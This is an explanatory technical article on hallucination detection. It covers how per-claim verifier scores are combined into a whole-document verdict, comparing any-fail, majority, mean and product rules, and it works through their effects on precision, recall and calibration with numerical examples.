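# From Claim Verdicts to a Document Verdict: Any-Fail, Majority and Weighted Rules in Hallucination Detection

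## Why do claim verdicts have to be combined at all?

Hallucinations are statements in machine-written text that the evidence does not support, and hallucination detection is the task of finding them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. Researchers distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world at large, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular text the model had to work from, such as an article it summarised. Most of the detectors discussed below test faithfulness, so they can count a true statement as a hallucination if the source text does not support it. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer has to come from the company's own policy documents, because such details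 vary between plans and change over time.

Here, *document* means the generated text being judged, and *source* means the evidence used to judge it. Usage varies in the literature, and summarisation papers often call the source article "the document".

Many detectors split a document into claims, which are sentences or shorter factual statements, and check each claim separately. But the person running the detector usually has to decide whether to publish the whole document, hold it back, or have the model rewrite it. Researchers also often score detectors against reference labels, called gold labels, that apply to the whole document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), for example, tests its detector, HallDetect, on four datasets with a single label per response. Such detectors therefore need a rule for combining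 claim verdicts into one document verdict, and the choice of rule matters because the verdict on a document can differ from the verdicts on its individual claims.

Claim-level and response-level error rates can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, reports both. The model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, slightly less than GPT-4o's 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major wrong claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Length may be part of the reason, since o3 made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8) and longer answers have more places to go wrong, though the response-level figure also depends on severity because it counts only major errors. Measured improvement can also differ between the two levels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*,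 that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines its response-level hallucination rate by whether the model makes any error at all, which is already a strict rule for combining claims.

### The pipeline

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family of methods using three functions. The first maps a response to a set of units, the second gives each unit a score between 0 and 1, and the third combines any finite list of such scores into a single number between 0 and 1. A threshold then converts that number into a flag. These methods use other answers sampled from the same model as evidence. A faithfulness detector uses a source instead, so it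 needs one more step to find the relevant part of that source.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows the steps at work. The source has four sentences about a free trial:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

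A chatbot has answered a question about the rules, and the detector has to judge the answer.

A language model splits the answer into five claims: the policy applies to all users; verification is not required; the trial lasts 14 days; verified new users can get a one-time 7-day extension; the trial includes priority email support. Each claim has to make sense by itself, with its negations and quantities intact. The model receives only the answer, so that the source cannot affect the wording of the claims.

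Real sources can run to dozens of sentences, so the system cuts them into overlapping windows to find evidence. By default, each window has 25 sentences and overlaps the next by 10, while the toy example uses two-sentence windows with an overlap of one. HallDetect instead cuts the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, giving at most 31 pieces to compare with each claim.

*Scoring.* A model called a verifier compares one claim at a time with each piece of evidence from the source. It returns a label or a support score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the claim. Here the source contradicts the first two claims, supports the next two, and has nothing about email support.

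An aggregation rule combines the five results into one. Yu and colleagues flag the answer if any claim fails. Three of the five fail here, so a majority rule would flag it too. If the email support had been the only mistake, their rule would still have flagged the answer, but a majority rule would not have.

If the combined result is a number, a cutoff turns it into a yes-or-no verdict. Oukelmoun and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 on every dataset. Some detectors instead apply the cutoff to each claim's score and then combine the resulting verdicts.

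### Natural language inference

The verifier in many of these systems is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which determines the logical relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines three labels for this relation. *Entailment* means that one can infer the hypothesis from the premise. For example, if two women are hugging each other, they are showing affection. *Contradiction* means that one can infer the negation of the hypothesis. If a man is running a coding example, he is not sleeping. *Neutral* covers all other cases. If some musicians are performing for us, they may or may not be famous.

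In hallucination detection, the premise is the source, or a piece of it, and the hypothesis is the claim. The neutral label is awkward here because it covers claims that a model has added. Yu and colleagues call these claims baseless and count them as failures, as they do contradicted claims. A detector that looked only for contradictions would miss the claim about email support.

An NLI model outputs probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that sum to 1, and a detector has to turn them into one support score. Bouchard and colleagues list three common ways: take the entailment probability *p*(E), take one minus the contradiction probability *p*(C), or drop the neutral class and compute *p*(E) / (*p*(E) + *p*(C)). These can give very different scores. If the model gives an invented detail 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, the first formula yields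 0.05, the second 0.95 and the third 0.50. HallDetect subtracts the highest contradiction probability found anywhere in the source from the highest entailment probability, so a claim that is neutral throughout scores near zero and is treated as unsupported. Aggregation rules combine these scores, so the choice of formula can change the document verdict.

### Two combining steps

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, made NLI work for checking summaries after earlier attempts had done barely better than guessing. In their example, the verifier compares each of four source sentences with each of three summary sentences, producing a four-by-three matrix of entailment probabilities.

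| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler of the two SummaC methods reduces the twelve numbers to one in two steps. It first takes the maximum of each column, which is the strongest support that any source sentence gives to that summary sentence. It then averages the three maximums, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, to give the summary a score of 0.67. Without the faulty third sentence, the average would be 0.985.

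The maximum and the average do different jobs. Taking the maximum down a column combines *evidence for one claim*. A claim needs support somewhere in the source, and it does not matter that most source sentences are about something else. Averaging along the bottom row combines *claims*, and there it matters a good deal that one of them has no support. With a cutoff of 0.5 the average passes this summary. The minimum of the same three numbers, 0.04, fails it. (Laban and colleagues did compare several operators for both steps, and the average won the second on their benchmark.)

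Yu and colleagues call the step over pieces of the source an OR-join and the step over claims an AND-join. In the OR-join, a claim is contradicted if any window of the source contradicts it, supported if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and otherwise has no basis so far. In the AND-join, the answer passes only if every claim passes. From here on, *aggregation rule* refers only to the step over claims.

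Mistakes in the first step still reach the second. In the free-trial example, the claim about the 7-day extension depends on the first, second and fourth source sentences. No two-sentence window contains all three, so the OR-join marks this correct claim as unsupported. The system fixes the mistake by checking the claim again against the full source. Without this recheck, the aggregation rule would treat the claim as a real error.

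### Checking the whole text at once

A detector could avoid the second step by giving the verifier the entire source as premise and the entire document as hypothesis. Laban and colleagues tried this on the summary above, and the NLI model gave an entailment probability of 0.91. That is wrong because, by definition, a source entails a text only if it entails every part of it, and this source does not entail the third sentence.

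Their explanation is a mismatch in length. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, which people wrote in a task based on image captions. A model trained on such pairs has had little practice with a long hypothesis that is correct except for one error, and the correct parts seem to outweigh the error.

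Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the dilution effect. On QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of news summaries with human labels, their NLI model caught 51.7% of the hallucinated summaries when it judged whole texts, and 83.3% of its flags were correct. HallDetect, which uses the same NLI model on separate claims, caught between 96.1% and 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but between 58.0% and 64.3% of its flags were correct. The researchers warn that HallDetect also splits the source, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of splitting the document. The flagging rule also differs, which matters more for aggregation. HallDetect flags a response if any claim's contradiction score matches or exceeds its entailment score, and such a rule raises the number of flags, right and wrong, regardless of the verifier. Some of the gain in caught hallucinations, and probably some of the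 extra false alarms, must come from the rule.

Other comparisons find a smaller gap. Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini, the model used in their pipeline, to mark the hallucinated passages of an answer in a single prompt. On 408 carefully relabelled answers, it caught 63.0% of the hallucinated ones, against 71.8% for the full pipeline, and a nearly equal share of its flags were correct. In the SummaC experiments, a weaker NLI model's balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%, rose from 56.4% to 70.3% when it compared sentence pairs instead of whole texts. A model also trained on a second dataset, VitaminC, scored 72.1% with both set-ups. Whole-text checking can therefore miss a local error, but how often it does depends on the verifier, and a strong enough model may not need the document split up to detect that something is wrong.

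Locating hallucinations may still require splitting the document into claims. In the same test by Yu and colleagues, the single prompt was far worse than the pipeline at locating hallucinated passages, with an overlap score (F1, defined below) of 0.081 against 0.404. A reviewer correcting a report wants the failed claim and the source passage that refutes it, so claim verdicts are worth keeping even where a single score would detect hallucinations equally well.

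### Measuring a detector

The few standard measures needed to compare aggregation rules all come from a table of counts. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 documents, of which 200 are hallucinated according to the gold labels.

| Gold label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Faithful | 80 | 720 | 800 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hallucinated, here 160 of 240, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated documents that the detector flags, 160 of 200, or 0.80. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 here. The *document false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful documents that the detector flags, 80 of 800, or 0.10. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 80 of 240. The *base rate* is the share of all documents that are hallucinated, here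 0.20.

Precision depends on the base rate, and recall and the false-alarm rate do not, at least as long as the documents within each class stay the same. Writing π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the document false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark, the share of inconsistent summaries (the base rate) ranges from 9.4% in SummEval to 93.4% in Polytope. A detector with recall R = 0.80 and false-positive rate F = 0.10 on both would have a precision of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.99 on Polytope. F1 also depends on the base rate. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.33 at a base rate of 0.20 and 0.67 at a base rate of 0.50. For this reason, Oukelmoun and colleagues caution that F1 at a fixed cutoff overstates the performance of their method, which flags readily, on datasets with many hallucinations.

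*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of faithful documents that pass. In the example it is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, and a detector that flags everything or nothing gets 0.50. Laban and colleagues chose it as their main measure because it does not depend on the base rate. They also picked a separate cutoff for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. Someone with a new kind of document may not have such examples.

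*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also removes the need to choose a cutoff. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves across the scale. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated document gets a worse score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An aggregation rule can rank documents very well and still perform badly at a cutoff of 0.5, for instance if nearly all its scores fall below that point. For a rule that returns only yes or no, the curve has a single corner and the area equals balanced accuracy.

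The figures above treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, the one the detector is looking for, as do Yu and colleagues and Oukelmoun and colleagues. Laban and colleagues count *consistent* summaries as positive, which changes what precision and recall measure. Precision becomes the share of passed documents that are faithful, 720 of 760 in the table, or 0.95. Recall becomes the share of faithful documents that pass, 0.90, which is one minus the document false-alarm rate. The same verdicts therefore give a precision of 0.67 under the first convention and 0.95 under the second. A stricter rule can only add flags, so it can't lower recall under the first convention or raise it under the second. Balanced accuracy is the same under both, and so is AUROC once the direction of the score is reversed to match.

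## What exactly are the rules?

Suppose a verifier gives the *n* claims in a document support scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Under some aggregation rules, a claim fails if its score is below a claim cutoff *t*, and the detector counts the failures. Other rules combine the scores directly into one number, which the detector compares with a document cutoff *c*.

A document with ten claims can illustrate all the rules. Nine claims score 0.95 and look sound, and the tenth scores 0.10 and looks invented.

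### Counting failures

Let *f* be the number of claims that fail. With *t* = 0.5, the example has *f* = 1.

| Rule | Flag the document if | Ten-claim example |
|---|---|---|
| Any-fail | f ≥ 1 | Flag |
| At least k failures | f ≥ k | Pass for k = 2 or more |
| Majority | f > n/2 | Pass |
| Supported share | (n − f)/n < c | Share 0.9, so pass unless c is above 0.9 |

The any-fail, at-least-*k* and majority rules are each equivalent to putting a threshold on a single claim score. If the *k*-th lowest score is below *t*, at least *k* claims fail; otherwise, at most *k* − 1 do. At-least-*k* therefore flags a document when its *k*-th lowest score is below *t*, and any-fail flags it when the minimum score is below *t*. Researchers can use this continuous score (the second-lowest, say) to compute an AUROC for a rule that otherwise returns only yes or no.

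The majority rule is roughly the same as checking whether the median claim score is below the cutoff *t*. With nine claims, more than half fail exactly when the fifth-lowest score, which is the median, is below *t*. With an even number of claims, the two tests can give different results. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and *t* is 0.5, two of the four claims fail, which is not a majority, but the median is 0.4, which is below *t*.

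The supported share is an at-least-*k* rule whose *k* grows with the number of claims, since it flags a document when *f* > (1 − *c*)*n*. It becomes any-fail at *c* = 1 and majority at *c* = 0.5. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page describes both settings for a metric in its testing library for language-model applications. The default passing threshold is 0.5, which gives a majority rule, and "strict mode" raises it to 1, which gives an any-fail rule.

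Between those two settings, the verdict can depend on how many claims an answer contains. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, puts the usual cutoff at 0.7 to 0.8 and works through two answers with one bad claim each. A medical answer lists three correct heart-attack symptoms, then recommends seeing a therapist when the source calls for immediate hospitalisation, so its share of good claims is 3/4, or 0.75. A technical-support answer gives two correct tips about a router and adds a harmless one about checking the account balance, so its share is 2/3, or 0.67. A cutoff of 0.7 passes the dangerous answer and flags the harmless one, only because the dangerous one has an extra correct claim.

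A metric's definition and its formula sometimes imply different rules. The *Faithfulness* page of Ragas, another testing library, defines a response as faithful if the source supports all its claims, which is an any-fail rule. But the score is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer that gets Einstein's birthplace right and his birthday wrong scores 0.5. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula and states that the metric ensures every claim is supported, which is true only when the score is exactly 1.

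A supported share also depends on the claim cutoff. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a cited claim as supported if its entailment probability is at least 0.5, and its absolute shares shift when the cutoff moves between 0.3 and 0.7. Changing the verifier barely moved the overall share (0.512 with one, 0.521 with the other), although the two agreed on only 74.9% of individual claims. A stable overall share therefore doesn't guarantee stable any-fail verdicts, which depend on which claims fail and in which documents.

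### Combining scores

The rules that work directly on scores can use how badly a claim failed, which counting throws away.

| Rule | Formula | Ten-claim example | Verdict at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest sᵢ | 0.10 | Flag |
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.865 | Pass |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.758 | Pass |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 0.514 | Pass, barely |
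| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0.063 | Flag |

Changing the cutoff can reverse any of these verdicts. At a cutoff of 0.6 the harmonic mean flags the document, at 0.8 the geometric mean does too, and at 0.9 all five rules do. At 0.05 none does. Calling one rule stricter than another therefore makes little sense without giving the cutoffs.

Some disagreements remain whatever cutoffs are chosen, because the rules rank documents differently. Take a second document with ten claims at 0.80 each. Its minimum and all three of its means are 0.80, and its product is 0.107. Four of the five rules rank the first document, with its apparently invented claim, below the second. The arithmetic mean ranks it above (0.865 against 0.80), so no cutoff on that mean will flag the first document and pass the second.

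The rules also respond differently to padding. Adding ten more claims at 0.95 to the original example leaves the minimum at 0.10 and lowers the product to 0.038, but it raises the arithmetic mean to 0.908, the geometric mean to 0.849 and the harmonic mean to 0.667. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating whether an AI agent completed its task. It objects to arithmetic and geometric means because, if every condition is necessary, high confidence in most of them should not make up for low confidence in one.

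*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the harmonic mean as a compromise between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. It splits Wikipedia sentences into subclaims, about three per sentence, and combines the subclaim scores into one score for each sentence. Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum more intuitive but quite sensitive to mistakes by the entailment model or the splitter. The harmonic mean may behave quite differently on a report than on single sentences, because one bad score matters less as the number of claims grows. Two claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10 have a harmonic mean of 0.25, which is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.514 and the document passes.

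HallDetect's hallucination score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, except that it jumps to 1 if any claim scores zero or less. Oukelmoun and colleagues note that low scores dominate a geometric mean, so the rule leans towards flagging a response even without the jump. This effect weakens as responses get longer. If nine claims score 0.95, the tenth must score below about 0.0015 to bring the geometric mean under 0.5. With only two other claims at 0.95, a score of 0.14 is low enough. In a ten-claim response, nearly all flags caused by a single bad claim must therefore come from the jump. Since an invented detail scores close to zero, the difference between 0.02 and −0.02 can decide the verdict on the whole response.

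If the scores are binary verdicts, 1 for supported and 0 for not supported, most of these distinctions disappear. The minimum, product, geometric mean and harmonic mean all match the any-fail rule, since each is 1 when every claim is supported and 0 otherwise (taking the harmonic mean as 0 when any score is 0). The arithmetic mean is the share of claims that are supported.

### One exponent from minimum to maximum

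The minimum and the three means belong to one family, the power mean, which Meshkov uses to make strictness adjustable:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The rule raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/*p*. At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. As *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum score, and as *p* goes to plus infinity it approaches the maximum.

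Negative exponents are strict because they turn low scores into large numbers. At *p* = −1, a score of 0.95 becomes 1.05 and a score of 0.10 becomes 10, so the one bad claim adds more to the sum than the nine good ones together. At *p* = −2, the bad claim adds 100 and each good claim adds only 1.11.

| Exponent p | −∞ | −10 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-claim example | 0.10 | 0.126 | 0.302 | 0.514 | 0.758 | 0.865 | 0.902 | 0.95 |

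The value never falls as the exponent *p* rises. At a cutoff of 0.5, the verdict on this document flips at a *p* of about −1.05. The exponent matters more when the scores are further apart. In Meshkov's example, with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, moving from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean raises the result only from 0.848 to 0.867. If all the scores are equal, the exponent has no effect.

Scores of exactly zero need care, since a negative power of zero is undefined. Meshkov replaces them with 10⁻⁹ when *p* is negative.

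The product is not in this family. It is the geometric mean raised to the power *n*, so a cutoff of *c* on the geometric mean is the same as a cutoff of *c*ⁿ on the product. The two rules rank documents with the same number of claims identically, but they can rank documents with different numbers of claims differently. For example, fourteen claims at 0.95 have a geometric mean of 0.95 but a product of 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.5 on the product would flag the document even though none of its claims is weak.

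### When the product is the right quantity

That flag may look like a defect, but there is a reading on which it is correct. If "faithful" means that the source supports every claim, the quantity to estimate is the probability that all the claims are supported together. King and colleagues write it out with the chain rule of probability:

P(all supported) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2, given claim 1) × P(claim 3, given claims 1 and 2) × …

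This holds however the claims are related. If they are independent given the evidence the detector has seen, each claim's probability of being supported does not depend on the other claims, and the product of these separate probabilities is the probability that the document contains no unsupported claim.

If a document has twenty claims, each with a 0.97 probability of being supported, the minimum and all three means are 0.97. The product is 0.54, so the document has a 46% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, assuming the claims are independent. Any rule that gives 0.97 therefore describes a typical claim and greatly overstates the chance that the whole document is supported.

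The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that claims with a score of 0.97 are supported 97% of the time. Small errors compound across claims. If the true rate behind those scores is 0.99, the probability that all twenty claims are supported is 0.82, and if it is 0.92, the probability is 0.19. Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration for scores that rate each claim by its agreement with other answers from the same model. Most claim-level methods were at best moderately calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share correct, was rarely below 0.1, and for three methods it was consistently above 0.6. With gaps of that size, the product of twenty scores may still rank documents usefully, but it is not a reliable probability.

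Independence is the other requirement. Without it, the separate probabilities fix only a range, which King and colleagues give as

max(0, s₁ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all supported) ≤ lowest sᵢ.

The minimum rule gives the upper end of the range, so its result can be read as the most favourable probability the scores allow. In the ten-claim example, the range is 0 to 0.10, so the document should be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 however the claims depend on each other. For the twenty claims at 0.97, the range is 0.40 to 0.97, so the verdict at 0.5 depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

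Claims in real text are often supported or unsupported together, for instance when two of them restate one fact. If two such claims each score 0.90, their joint probability is 0.90, but their product is 0.81 because it counts the same doubt twice. The labels in *WiCE* also suggest that support clusters. In its development set, annotators found 55.8% of subclaims supported, with an average of 2.7 subclaims per sentence. If support were independent and equally likely for every subclaim, a little over 20% of sentences would have had every subclaim supported, but 33.0% did. Some of this clustering need not bias the product, because a poorly chosen source lowers all the scores for a sentence, so the scores already account for it. The remaining clustering makes the product too low.

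Even when scores are well calibrated on average, one bad score can decide the outcome. King and colleagues describe an agent that tried to create a support case with a forbidden status. The system rejected it, and the agent then corrected the value and finished the task. The evidence given to the scoring model left out the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed policy got 0.10. Two other claims got 0.95 and 0.93, but the overall estimate fell to 0.08. Taking the lowest claim score as the overall estimate would have led to the same mistake.

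The splitting step must also produce claims that together state everything the document states and nothing else. If the splitter drops a sentence, the product is the probability that the document without that sentence is faithful.

### Any-fail in two current systems

Yu and colleagues define any-fail in their detector, RT4CHART, with two yes-or-no signals. The first is true if the source contradicts at least one claim, and the second is true if at least one claim is baseless. The answer counts as hallucinated if either signal is true. The system also gives the whole answer one of the three claim labels. The label is "contradicted" if any claim is contradicted, otherwise "baseless" if any claim is baseless, and otherwise "entailed". This is again a minimum, taken over labels in that order instead of over numbers.

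The free-trial answer therefore gets the label "contradicted". Without its two contradicted claims, it would be labeled "baseless". The ordering affects only which kind of failure a reviewer sees first, not whether the answer is flagged. The single label does not show the invented email support, but the separate signals still record it.

The OR-join over pieces of evidence instead ranks entailment above missing evidence. If the same order were used across claims, a document with one supported claim and one baseless claim would be labeled as supported.

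Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, apply any-fail twice. Their detector checks answers to factual questions against Google search results. They need a verdict on each sentence as well as on the response because one of their test sets has human labels for individual sentences. They attach each claim to the sentence it most resembles, if the similarity is at least 0.5. A sentence counts as hallucinated if any claim attached to it does, and a response counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does.

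Under any-fail, combining verdicts by sentence first makes almost no difference, because one failed claim fails its sentence, and one failed sentence fails the response. The exception is a claim that isn't similar enough to any sentence. Under the formulas in *JointCQ*, such a claim belongs to no sentence, so it cannot affect the response's verdict even if it is false.

Minimums and products also stay the same when computed in stages, but averages and majorities can change. Suppose the bad claim in the ten-claim example is in a sentence by itself and the other nine share a second sentence. Averaging within sentences and then across them gives (0.10 + 0.95)/2 = 0.525, while averaging all ten claims directly gives 0.865. For majorities, suppose a document has three sentences of three claims each, with two failed claims in the first, two in the second and none in the third. The document fails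 if the majority is taken within sentences and then across them, but passes if it is taken over all nine claims, because only four failed.

The same problem arises when researchers average over a dataset. If one document has 1 of 2 claims supported and another has 18 of 18, the mean of the two shares is 0.75, while the pooled share is 19/20, or 0.95. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which evaluates AI descriptions of disaster images, reports both averages and notes that pooling gives longer responses more weight.

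### No claims, and claims with a third label

Sometimes the splitter returns no claims, which may be because the document is a refusal or pure opinion, or because the extraction crashed. Any-fail passes such a document because it contains no failed claim, and a product over no factors is 1 by convention. The supported share is 0/0, so it is undefined, as are all the means. *DisasterVLG* leaves a response out of a score variant's average if that variant is undefined for the response. Xu and colleagues keep samples that fail or that they cannot verify, and count them as free of hallucination. Both conventions can make a system look better than it is, since dropping documents changes the set on which it is judged, and passing them gives it credit when the splitter breaks. It is safer to give documents with no extracted claims their own status and report how many there are.

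Three-way labels raise a similar question about single claims. Judging whether a neutral claim is true takes additional evidence, as Amazon Science's *New tool, dataset help detect hallucinations in large language models* points out, but an aggregation rule has to do something with the claim now, and the options give different results. The free-trial answer, with two supported claims, two contradicted and one neutral, has four possible supported shares:

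| Treatment of the neutral claim | Supported share | Verdict at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 2/5 = 0.40 | Flag |
| Counts as half | 2.5/5 = 0.50 | Pass |
| Leaves the calculation | 2/4 = 0.50 | Pass |
| Counts as a pass | 3/5 = 0.60 | Pass |

All four are in use. Yu and colleagues count the claim as a failure. Meshkov reports that some evaluation systems give an "unsure" verdict half weight and that others leave it out, which can make the document empty, with no claims to score, if the verifier is unsure about everything. DeepEval defines a truthful claim as one that contradicts nothing in the source, with an optional setting to penalise ambiguous claims. Its page is inconsistent, though, because the FAQ treats a true claim that is missing from the source as unfaithful.

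The treatment doesn't change the any-fail verdict on this answer, because the two contradictions are enough to flag it. The treatment would decide the verdict if the invented email support were the only fault.

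## How does the rule change precision and recall?

A verifier can miss a false claim or fail a true one, and the aggregation rule determines how these mistakes affect the document verdict. Let *s* be the probability that the verifier fails a false claim, meaning one that the source does not support, and *f* the probability that it wrongly fails a true one. A document has *n* claims, of which *k* are false. (In the counting rules above, *f* was the number of failed claims and *k* the number a rule requires. From here on they have these new meanings.)

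Suppose for now that the verifier's errors on different claims are independent. All *n* claims in a faithful document pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and otherwise any-fail flags the document:

document false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A hallucinated document escapes any-fail only if the verifier misses all *k* false claims and also passes all *n* − *k* true ones:

recall = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

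### One false claim in twenty

This example uses documents of 20 claims and a verifier with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05. A value of *s* near 0.8 is realistic, since a detector built on GPT-5-mini found 7,542 of 10,066 hallucinated passages (74.9%) in the *SHAM-Bench* (2026) benchmark, counting any overlap as a find. The example also assumes that 30% of documents are hallucinated, with one false claim each. If claims are false independently of each other, a 30% base rate means that about 1.8% of claims are false and 84% of hallucinated documents have exactly one false claim.

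Any-fail has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.642 and a recall of 1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.925. With these values, the earlier formula gives a precision of 0.38, compared with 0.30 for flagging every document.

A rule that requires two failures no longer flags documents with exactly one failed claim. In a faithful document, exactly one claim fails with probability 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377, so the false-alarm rate drops to 0.264. In a hallucinated document, the single failure can be the false claim (probability 0.302) or one of the 19 true ones (0.075). These probabilities also add up to 0.377, so recall drops to 0.547.

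| Flag the document if | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 claim fails | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| At least 2 claims fail | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| At least 11 claims fail (majority) | about 0 | about 0 | no flags in practice |

In a set of 1,000 documents, 300 of them hallucinated, the any-fail rule flags 726, 449 of them wrongly, and misses 23 hallucinated documents. The two-failure rule flags 349, 185 of them wrongly, but misses 136 hallucinated documents. The majority rule would flag about five in every billion hallucinated documents, because at least ten of the 19 true claims would have to fail.

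The looser rules perform better when each document contains more false claims. The next table gives recall, with precision in brackets, for the same verifier and base rate.

| False claims among 20 | At least 1 fails | At least 2 fail | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 (0.38) | 0.55 (0.47) | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 (0.40) | 0.95 (0.61) | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 (0.40) | 1.00 (0.62) | 0.38 (1.00) |
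| 15 | 1.00 (0.40) | 1.00 (0.62) | 0.86 (1.00) |

When three of a document's 20 claims are false, the two-failure rule has almost the same recall as any-fail and much higher precision. The majority rule misses most documents with 12 false claims, because the verifier catches fewer than ten of the 12 on average. With 15 false claims, the majority rule has a recall of 0.86 and almost no false alarms.

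The choice of rule therefore depends on whether errors are spread across many documents or grouped in a few. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of grouping in news articles, where annotators marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected if they were independent (0.0009 against 0.00044). People wrote those articles, though, and language models' errors may follow a different pattern.

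### Right verdict, wrong claim

Part of any-fail's recall comes from flagging hallucinated documents for the wrong reason. In the example with one false claim, the verifier catches that claim in 80% of hallucinated documents. In another 12.5%, it misses the false claim but wrongly fails a true one. Even a verifier that failed 5% of claims at random, true or false, would give any-fail a document recall of 0.64.

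The two-failure rule depends even more on the verifier failing true claims by mistake. A document with one false claim cannot reach two failures without such a mistake. Improving the verifier by lowering *f* would therefore make the detector miss more of these documents, and if *f* fell to zero, the rule's recall on them would fall from 0.55 to zero.

A stricter count credits a detection only if at least one false claim is among those that failed. Under any-fail, this localised recall is

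1 − (1 − s)ᵏ,

which is 0.80 in the example. Applying the same condition to precision lowers it from 0.38 to 0.33. A reviewer who receives one of these credited flags may still have to sort through others, because the verifier wrongly fails an average of 0.95 true claims in each hallucinated document. It fails the false claim and nothing else in only 30% of them.

*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of language-model answers based on the output of software tools, scores detecting an error and locating it separately. A detector gets response-level credit for reporting any error in a hallucinated answer, wherever the real error is. The span-level score counts a predicted passage only if its overlap with the marked passage is more than 0.75 of the text the two cover together. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026) describes a similar measure in radiology,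 which counts the detection of a lesion in a scan only if the observer also marks its position within an acceptable distance.

On a relabelled version of the RAGTruth benchmark, Yu and colleagues report an answer-level recall of 0.920 for RT4CHART, the any-fail detector from the free-trial example, but the passages it marked covered only 58.6% of the hallucinated text. Luck cannot explain the whole gap, because a detector that finds one of three errors has correctly flagged the answer and still missed most of the hallucinated text.

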